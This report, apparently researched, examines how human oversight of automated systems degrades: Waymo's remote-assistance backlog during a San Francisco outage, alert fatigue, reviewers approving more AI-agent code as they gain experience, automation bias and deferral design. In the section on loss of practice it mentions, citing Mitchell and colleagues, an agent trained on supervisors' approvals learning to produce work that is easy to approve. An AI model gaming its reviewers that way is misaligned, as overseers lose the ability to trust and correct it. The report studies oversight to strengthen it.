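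The company counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, about two per vehicle, and noted that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the vehicle resumed driving by itself. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

The delays also affected others in the city. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo vehicle held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. People may have reported some incidents late, but the timing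 is also consistent with a backlog, which remains after new work stops coming in.

A second queue formed on the telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had slowed its answers to both its vehicles and the dispatchers. The city had a similar problem in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the line without getting an effective response.

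In normal conditions, Waymo's remote workers answer within seconds. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published two months after the outage. They work as a shared pool, and Waymo sets their number from forecasts of requests by city and time of day, as it explained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. This is efficient for ordinary variation, but the forecasts help little when hundreds of vehicles in one city meet the same problem.

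A rough calculation suggests that the number of workers was only part of the problem. Suppose all 70 had been free to help San Francisco, all 829 vehicles had requested help at once, and each answer took 20 seconds. Each worker would have had about 12 requests, and the last vehicle would have waited four minutes. Fewer workers were probably available, since they also served other cities and each request can go only to someone certified for it. Even so, stops of 40 minutes are hard to explain without repeated requests, blocked roads or a badly managed queue.

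The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the last two possibilities soon after the outage, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He speculated that poor sorting and assignment of requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of workers would produce. He also noticed that some vehicles were blocking one another. A vehicle at the back of such a jam can't act on an answer until the one in front has moved, so the order of the answers matters as well as their number. Unlike an insurance claim, a waiting vehicle can also create new requests by obstructing others.

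Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the vehicles' software. Fortune reported his view that the company could not handle so many vehicles needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have problems. Waymo's account gives some support to its slower response, since the surge began less than an hour before the suspension. But firefighters had found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the emergency line from about 3 p.m. By then, parts of the city had been without power for hours, and darkness was approaching.

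Waymo has since added a way to mark areas that have lost power, which gives its vehicles more context, so they ask for confirmation less often at dark signals. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests and a system for prioritizing problems. A cautious rule can produce many more requests as a fleet grows. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and was adapting them to its present size.

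When vehicles ask for help less often, coverage rises because they make more of the decisions themselves. Whether this is safe depends on how often an unassisted vehicle misjudges a dark intersection, and Waymo's filing does not include that error rate. Outsiders cannot work out the remote workers' utilisation either. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. It also found that no federal standards govern remote assistance.

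Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants regulators to ensure that backup remote operations exist for catastrophic failures. San Francisco asked the state for emergency plans scaled to the size of each fleet and tested in exercises with the city. In reply to the commission's questions, Waymo said the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current proceeding.

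California's two regulators both said they were looking into the outage. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has since adopted rules that require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and allow emergency officials to order vehicles out of an area electronically (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). The department can also limit fleet size when public safety requires it, and companies must report more about immobilised vehicles (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

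The 30-second rule limits the wait on the emergency telephone line, but answering a call does not by itself move a vehicle. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers permits, exemptions, service areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It has no section on the outage or on remote-assistance capacity.

Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's celebrations on 4 July 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, before storms forecast for Thanksgiving week arrived, the company announced a pause in its Bay Area service (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

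## What heavy load does to reviewers' attention

The insurer's backlog grows by 30 claims an hour only if the reviewers keep spending six minutes on each claim. They could keep pace with 80 claims an hour by spending less than four minutes on each, but q, the share of deferred claims that they decide correctly, would probably fall.

Alert fatigue is the usual name for this kind of decline, in which people respond less to alerts or review requests as they receive more of them. At least four mechanisms can contribute to it, and a remedy for one may not address another.

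| Mechanism | When reviewers do worse | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Too much information per case | On cases with many messages or documents, even on a quiet day | Removing material that rarely matters |
| Habituation to repeated requests | After many similar requests, even with plenty of time | Fewer repeats, a changed presentation, a change of reviewer |
| Tiredness over a session | Late in a session, with recovery after a rest | Breaks and shorter sessions |
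| Less time per case | Whenever cases arrive quickly, even at the start of a shift | More reviewers or fewer cases |

An operator can use these patterns to find the cause of reviewers' mistakes. If the insurer's reviewers make most of their mistakes on claims with long files, shorter files should help more than longer breaks. A surge can set off all four mechanisms at once. After a storm, reviewers may face 80 similar claims an hour, each with extra documents, and work through lunch to finish them.

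### Too many reminders and repeated reminders

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared information overload with habituation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, between January 2010 and June 2013. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of these reminders. The same clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of their drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall.

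The acceptance rate was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10 percent lower for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These reductions are relative, so a clinician who accepts 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would accept 14 percent at four. If the extra reminder caused the drop, adding it would lower the number accepted from 0.60 to 0.56 per visit.

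The study compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot establish that overload was the cause. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients whose other problems came first, although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses. Overload alone also does not explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between clinicians, such as how many of their patients take many medicines.

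The number of patients clinicians saw in a year had no detectable effect on how often they accepted reminders. But an annual total does not distinguish a rushed clinician from one who works more days, and the researchers had no data on time pressure. Their finding therefore gives little indication of what happens in an hour when reviews double.

To test for habituation, the researchers checked whether acceptance of six new reminders peaked early and then declined. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed this pattern, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are a small sample, and these clinicians, who already received thousands a year, may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared.

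It is also unclear why clinicians override repeated reminders. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode later copies for the same patient 88 percent of the time. They may have acted out of habit, or they may have had a good reason the first time that still applied.

Ancker and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. In a randomised trial of public health messages, Baseman and colleagues found that each additional message per week lowered the odds of recalling a message's content by 41 percent. Embi and Leonard found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks, which is consistent with habituation. But van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden across the studies they reviewed, and Bryant and colleagues found none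 in their own data.

Some of the evidence for overload is weaker than it looks. After a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent, but this could have happened without any change in their attention. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will still override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 percent.

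Recent hospital research found more evidence of habituation than Ancker and colleagues did. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some had stopped noticing certain alerts or dismissed them after glancing at the title. A mistake or a new role could interrupt this habit, but it tended to return. Others described the opposite problem of alerts that took too much effort to interpret. Interviews with volunteers cannot show how common either problem is, but they suggest that the same hospital may need remedies for both.

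*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms or switch them off.

Removing alerts does not necessarily change what doctors do. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 55 percent of the physicians surveyed said they dismissed alerts without reading them. Their hospital then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The removed alerts apparently had little effect on prescribing, which is a good reason to remove them, but this does not show that doctors read the remaining ones more carefully.

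The insurer might show reviewers a confidence score, three warning flags and a list of similar past claims alongside a deferred claim. Each might look useful alone, but if most of the flags turn out to be irrelevant, reviewers may stop reading the flags, including the one that matters.

### Growing approval of AI-written code

Code review provides a longer record of the same people handling similar requests. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. A reviewer could approve a change, request revisions or only comment. The table compares the reviews people gave when they were least experienced with those they gave when they were most experienced.

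| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Revisions requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving and 20 percent did not change.

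Reviewers probably did not become more lenient overall, because their approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. In January 2025, they approved 37.8 percent of human changes and 30.7 percent of agents' changes. By June, their approval rate for agents' changes was about 10 percentage points higher than for human ones. The agents' changes did not get smaller, so size does not explain the shift either.

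To test whether approval rose because the agents had improved over the year, the researchers estimated for each reviewer whether it rose with the number of reviews completed or with the date. Approval rose with experience for 65 percent of reviewers, while the date made little difference on average. This is only weak evidence against a general improvement in the agents. Half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and experience and date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate for any one person.

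The code could also improve within a project as its reviewers gain experience. A team may learn which tasks an agent does well and write better instructions for it. More of the agent's later code would then deserve approval, even if the agent had not improved on other projects.

Reviewers may also have learned, correctly, that they could trust the agents. The researchers consider habituation more likely because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They reason that someone with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But a reviewer who inspects good code closely will find less to comment on, so approvals would rise and comments would fall under either explanation.

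The median wait between the submission of a change and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. A growing backlog could explain the longer wait, and it could also have pushed reviewers to spend less time on each change. The data do not include how long reviewers spent reading code.

The study shows that people became more willing to approve agents' code as they reviewed more of it, but not that they became careless. Testing for carelessness would require counting the defects they missed. If reviewers approved more changes but let through no more bugs per change, the added approvals would look like justified trust.

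### Tiredness over a session

The idea that attention fades during a long watch dates from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement. It has influenced work rules in several fields, including breaks every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners.

Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 mammogram readers, *Effect of time of day*, by Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020). Specificity fell 11 points by late morning, recovered to 81.4 percent in the mid-afternoon, and fell again to 74.0 percent in the late afternoon. This pattern would fit tiredness that lifts after a lunch break. The readers' ability to find cancers did not change significantly, so the less accurate hours brought more false alarms.

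*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, analysed real screening by 360 experts, who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout a session, even after examining 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and their average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

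In half of the trial, two experts examined the same women's mammograms in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on. Easier cases at the end of each session therefore cannot explain the change. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that experts should work in uninterrupted sessions of a length they choose themselves.

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, analyzed 2.9 million readings from Norway and found that radiologists flagged a slightly smaller share of cancers later in a batch. Between the 10th and 150th mammogram, that share fell from 88.6 to 85.9 percent, and the median reading time fell from 35 to 23 seconds. Per 1,000 readings, this meant about 11 fewer false alarms and 0.3 fewer cancers flagged. The researchers attributed 17 percent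 of the decline in flagged cancers to the shorter reading time. They counted only cancers found through screening, so they could not measure how often both radiologists reading a mammogram missed a cancer.

In both countries, readers became less willing to raise an alarm as a session went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no loss in the experts' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. Instead, the experts seem to have required stronger signs before recalling a woman and to have stopped searching sooner. In English screening, where fewer than 1 percent of women had a cancer that screening detected, this change prevented many unnecessary tests. In the insurer's queue, however, the system's own answer would be wrong on a quarter of the claims, so reviewers who grew readier to accept the system's answer could miss many more errors than in screening.

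These experts also set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted, which a reviewer facing a saturated queue cannot do. The screening studies are therefore good evidence against a fixed 30-minute limit for skilled, self-paced work, but they do not show that people can work through a surge without losing accuracy.

### Less time per case

The best evidence on time comes from the US Patent Office, which sets how many hours its examiners should spend on an application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. In artificial intelligence, the allowance fell from 45.1 hours at grade 7 to 23.4 hours at grade 14, so examiners got less time for the same kind of work with each promotion.

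Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. Between grades 7 and 14, an examiner's grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points, or by 10.3 points after a separate adjustment for years of experience. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take a long time because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents.

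Many of the additional patents were probably weak. Inventors who received US patents from examiners with less time were less likely to patent the same inventions at the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application.

Promotion could change an examiner's behaviour for reasons other than the time allowance. The last two promotions also brought more freedom from supervision, but grant rates rose at the earlier ones too. Higher pay and growing laziness are poor explanations because grant rates eventually fell within a grade, where salaries kept rising but the time allowance stayed the same.

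Examiners with less time erred toward granting patents because the rules make granting easier than rejecting. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who has not found a reason to reject it must grant it. Frakes and Wasserman point out that a grant also requires almost no written justification.

The same could happen at the insurer. If reviewers can pay a claim with one click but must write a letter to deny it, hurried reviewers will tend to pay too many claims. If payment requires a long form and denial does not, they will tend to deny too many, and customers will lose payments they are owed.

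When the number of reviews doubles, the number of missed errors can grow almost fivefold. Suppose reviewers see the system's low-confidence answer, a six-minute review catches 90 percent of wrong answers, and each minute of review catches the same proportion of the errors that remain. In an ordinary hour, 10 of the 40 deferred claims have a wrong answer, and reviewers miss one. In the hour with harder claims, 20 of the 80 have a wrong answer. If reviewers spend 3.75 minutes on each claim, they catch only 76 percent of the wrong answers and miss nearly five.

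The insurer might not notice, because its records would show the reviewers correcting 15 wrong answers an hour instead of nine, which looks like an improvement. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors their reviewers detect and don't see the ones reviewers miss.

### Why a careful reviewer may check less

Bartolucci and Vivo model a rational reviewer who checks less when the queue is long, even without tiredness or habit. The reviewer receives drafts written by an AI tool, can guess how risky each one is, and can let a draft through unchecked. Checking prevents errors but delays every other task in the queue.

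Let π be the probability that a draft contains an error, K the loss if the error escapes, and r the hours spent checking. The constant κ measures how quickly checking removes errors, and θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other tasks. The reviewer chooses r to minimise

expected cost = Kπe^(−κr) + θr

The first term is the expected loss from an error that survives the check, and the second is the cost of checking. The best choice is to check a draft only if

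π > θ / (κK)

and then to spend

r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

When θ rises, the reviewer lets more drafts through unchecked and spends less time on the others. They skip any draft whose risk is below θ/(κK) and stop checking the others once the remaining risk falls to that level, because another minute would do more good elsewhere in the queue.

The cost θ depends on the queue. Longer checks lengthen the queue and so raise θ, which makes shorter checks worthwhile. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the value of θ that is consistent with the queue it produces. In their example, the number of drafts arriving stays the same but risky drafts become more common, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from a risk of 10.6 percent to 32.9 percent. The table applies their formulas to drafts at four levels of risk.

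| Risk before checking | Checking time, ordinary mix | Checking time, riskier mix | Risk left, ordinary mix | Risk left, riskier mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 19 minutes | none | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 27 minutes | 11% | 33% |

The draft with a 50 percent risk is equally dangerous in both settings, but the reviewer spends less than a third as long on it when the mix is riskier. Utilisation rises only from 0.50 to 0.62, so the reviewer is still far from overwhelmed. Rational reviewers may therefore start to review less carefully well before the queue saturates.

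Bartolucci and Vivo derived this result theoretically, using numbers they chose, and did not test it on real reviewers. It assumes that people can judge the risk of a draft at a glance and that they weigh delays to other tasks as the organisation would. A reviewer with a daily quota may give delays too much weight, while one who faces punishment for every missed error may give them too little.

The model fits deferred cases only if reviewers can let the machine's answer stand. If they can, its example numbers are worrying. The system's answer on an average claim in the insurer's queue has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, and reviewers would check that claim under the ordinary mix but not under the riskier one.

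### Inattention and impossible workloads

Rubber-stamping means approving cases without the examination that review is supposed to provide. Naito argues that substantive review is possible only if reviewers have enough time to examine all the cases properly. In queueing terms, utilisation must not exceed 1.

In an ordinary hour, the insurer's team is well within this limit. A reviewer who approves a claim after 20 seconds had time to read it for longer, so the likely causes are habit, tiredness, a cluttered screen or the expectation that nearly every claim is fine. Better design can address all of these. When 80 claims arrive in an hour, the team can give only 50 of them the full six minutes, however diligent the reviewers are. They can let the rest wait or examine some or all of the claims less carefully.

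Naito describes this condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the time a proper examination takes is hard to measure. If the insurer timed reviews during a busy month, it would count hurried reviews as proper ones and conclude that the team had enough time. It would get a better estimate by timing reviews in quiet periods and checking how many errors reviewers miss at different speeds.

Reviewers can also be overloaded when their average weekly workload looks manageable. A team may have enough time over the week but not on Tuesday afternoon, when a damaged scanner sends it hundreds of images. If managers tolerate a backlog, reviewers can work through the images at their normal pace on Wednesday, but if managers insist on clearing the queue every evening, Tuesday's workload is impossible.

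Many cases fall between the two extremes. The clinicians in New York who overrode nearly all their drug alerts may have judged correctly that most were useless. The code reviewers may have rightly trusted the agents, formed a careless habit, or hurried because the wait for reviews was growing. Approval rates alone can't show which explanation is right. To find out, a manager has to compare the time reviewers had with the time they used and the errors they missed.

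Rest, variety, clearer screens and feedback on their mistakes may help reviewers who stop reading despite having enough time. If reviewers do not have enough time, the organisation has to send them fewer cases, add people or accept longer waits. If it only tells them to be more careful, and they obey, the queue will grow by 30 claims an hour.

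## How the machine's output and its abstention affect the reviewer's judgement

A machine's output can mislead even a rested reviewer with plenty of time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, without independent evidence or even when such evidence contradicts it. Researchers first saw it in pilots, who either accepted the autopilot's output blindly or failed to act unless it alerted them, according to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023). At the insurer, a reviewer might pay a fraudulent claim because the software suggests it, or overlook a forged receipt because the software did not flag it.

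### Acting on a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

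| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study compared readings with right and wrong suggestions but included no unaided readings, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use. However, its 30 percent error rate is realistic for deferred cases, since the insurer's system would be wrong on 25 percent of the claims it defers. A reviewer of deferred claims would at least know that the system was unsure, whereas the radiologists had just seen it get ten out of ten right.

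Experience may protect reviewers more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without the false marks, but in only 23 percent with them. Very experienced readers did so in 63 percent of readings both with and without the marks, although each group contributed only 30 readings in each condition.

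Training does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group given unaltered advice. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group. Sánchez points out that all the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it made them less vulnerable.

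Similar errors occur outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from a machine. A second reviewer who can see a colleague's decision may therefore be misled almost as easily as one who sees the machine's.

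### Missing what the machine did not flag

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham pilot study that tested how readers are affected when an AI tool fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, and again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. Readers typically found 71 percent of these cancers unaided but 39 percent with the tool. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these mammograms when readers had the tool.

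On healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers were right 39 percent of the time with the tool and 21 percent without it. The findings of Dratsch and colleagues would not lead one to expect this improvement. The tool gave each mark a score, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one example, where the highest of three marks scored 35 out of 100, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool and two did with it. The researchers chose an unusually difficult set of mammograms, so the size of these effects in ordinary screening is unknown.

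A deferral screen can also lead reviewers to overlook what the software didn't flag. If the software highlights two suspicious documents in a deferred insurance claim, for example, reviewers may examine those two closely and skim the rest.

### Clinicians who received partial answers

A machine that has abstained can still influence the reviewer. It may show a tentative answer, or answer some questions about a case and leave others blank. Even if it reports only that it has abstained, the reviewer could take this as a warning that the case is hard or as a hint that the machine found nothing.

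Jabbour and colleagues tested partial answers with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The researchers wrote up the cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have more than one of these, and each has its own standard treatment. For each patient, the clinicians decided which of the three treatments to give. An AI model scored how likely each cause was, from 0 to 100.

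Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three before the researchers introduced the AI tool. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores and 134 to see a version that withheld scores likely to mislead them. This version showed "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld score and still displayed the patient's other scores. To continue, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the model might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

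The results below cover only the conditions on which the model was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Model's score shown | Model's score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the misleading scores eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a deferral to mean that the model had not found the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have brought the other causes to mind more easily. A clinician who sees "heart failure: likely" beside a blank for pneumonia may treat the heart failure and stop there.

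Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with the tools may help, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

### What this does to simulations of human-machine teams

A simulation that used the clinicians' unaided answers wherever a score was withheld would have predicted that withholding scores raised accuracy from 50 to 62 percent. Measured accuracy rose to 55 percent, less than half the predicted gain. The simulation would also have predicted that clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments, when they actually missed 42.

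An operator who watched only overall accuracy might not notice the mistake. In the formula R = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)q, lowering q from 0.62 to 0.55 reduces R by only about 0.3 percentage points if the system abstains on 4 percent of cases, but by 1.6 points if a distribution shift raises the abstention rate to 23 percent.

The evidence against the simulations is stronger for the type of error than for accuracy, because the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant but the fall in accuracy from 62 to 55 percent was not. The researchers did not test the difference between showing and withholding the scores. The clinicians also answered an online survey about written cases, without the pressure of a real patient. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the later errors.

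The deferrals were also unrealistically good. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so about nine in ten withheld scores were wrong. This let them study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the deferral rule. A real system has to rely on its confidence, so it would show some wrong scores and withhold many right ones.

### Four messages about a wildlife photograph

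Bondi and colleagues studied the simpler task of deciding whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. They recruited 198 people online, told them about the AI model and had them practise on ten photographs with its help. Each participant then judged 80 photographs about which the model was unsure, chosen so that its answer was right for half of them. Each photograph came with one of four messages, which differed in whether they included a notice of the deferral and whether they included the model's prediction.

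| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not announced | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Deferral announced | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

(The right-hand column follows from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

Participants did best when told that the model had deferred but not shown its prediction. The researchers believe that people took the notice to mean the photograph was hard and concentrated more, but they did not record how long participants looked at each photograph.

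On photographs the model got wrong, participants were right 41.9 percent of the time when the message showed only the model's prediction, which is worse than guessing, and about half the time with the other messages. Compared with no message, a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and a right one raised it by 5.1. Right predictions helped less because participants already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it got right. Participants also followed the prediction more when they were unsure of their own answer, as reviewers of deferred cases often are.

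Whether to show a tentative answer thus depends on how often it is right. If p is the share of deferred cases for which the model's answer is right, these figures imply that showing it changes the reviewer's accuracy by

5.1p − 8.7(1 − p) percentage points

The result is positive only if p is above 0.63. It was 0.5 in the experiment, and the predictions did harm. The insurer's system would be right on 75 percent of the claims it defers, so by this calculation showing its answers would add 1.7 points. That is a small gain to weigh against the risk that reviewers start confirming answers without reading the claims. The two effects could be much larger or smaller in another task.

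### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Telling participants that the model had deferred improved their judgement in the wildlife experiment, but clinicians who saw deferral messages missed more treatments than they had without AI. The other information on the screen most likely explains the difference. When the wildlife model's prediction was hidden, participants saw no machine output that could compete with their own view. The clinicians saw the model's output for some causes next to a blank for another.

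The experiments also made different comparisons. Everyone in the wildlife study knew about the model, so the results show the effect of changing the message. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians using the tool with the same clinicians before they had seen it. They did not test withholding a score without any message, so the missed treatments could have come from the visible scores rather than the words "the model defers to you". Testing clinicians with all three scores withheld would help separate these explanations.

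A simulation based on unaided answers would have underestimated how well the wildlife participants did when they learned of the deferral, and overestimated how well the clinicians did. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other data or for people with different expertise, although two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew the model had deferred.

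The selection of cases can also affect judgement, whatever the message. Participants in a user study from *Too Much of the Same* (2026) were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their assigned cases. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one, much as someone taking a multiple-choice test may distrust a fifth "B" in a row. If nearly all the claims deferred after a storm are payable, some reviewers may reject good claims because so many approvals feel suspicious.

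### Loss of practice

Automation can also weaken reviewers' skills over months or years. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. People who supervise an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence or work through problems themselves, so they gradually lose the skills that supervision requires. If developers then train the agent on these supervisors' approvals, it may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

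Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. Their position paper draws on other people's research and is mainly about supervisors who watch or approve, while a reviewer who decides deferred cases still practises making decisions.

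For such a reviewer, the skill most at risk may be handling ordinary cases. The insurer's system settles 960 of every 1,000 claims by itself. After two years, the reviewers might be excellent at disputed storm damage but slow at simple claims and unsure what a normal one looks like. New staff might never have learned to handle simple claims. If the system then failed, people would have to handle all the ordinary claims at once.

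The closest measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. In procedures performed without AI, nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before AI became routine there, and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because different patients, seasonal variation or other changes could explain the fall. The setting also differs from deferral, because these doctors had been using AI as an aid in other procedures, while a reviewer of deferred cases stops seeing the easy ones.

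Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flight experience. However, they conclude that no existing study isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to detect errors unaided, or establishes how long retraining takes to restore that ability.

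Gan and Gan also built a mathematical model of an organisation that pays for human practice only as far as it reduces expected costs. In their example, an organisation with a mediocre automated checker detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the organisation detects 99.3 percent while the checker works, but it stops paying for practice and detects only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. These figures depend on the inputs they chose, but they show how a sensible decision to save money on practice can leave an organisation unprepared for the checker to fail.

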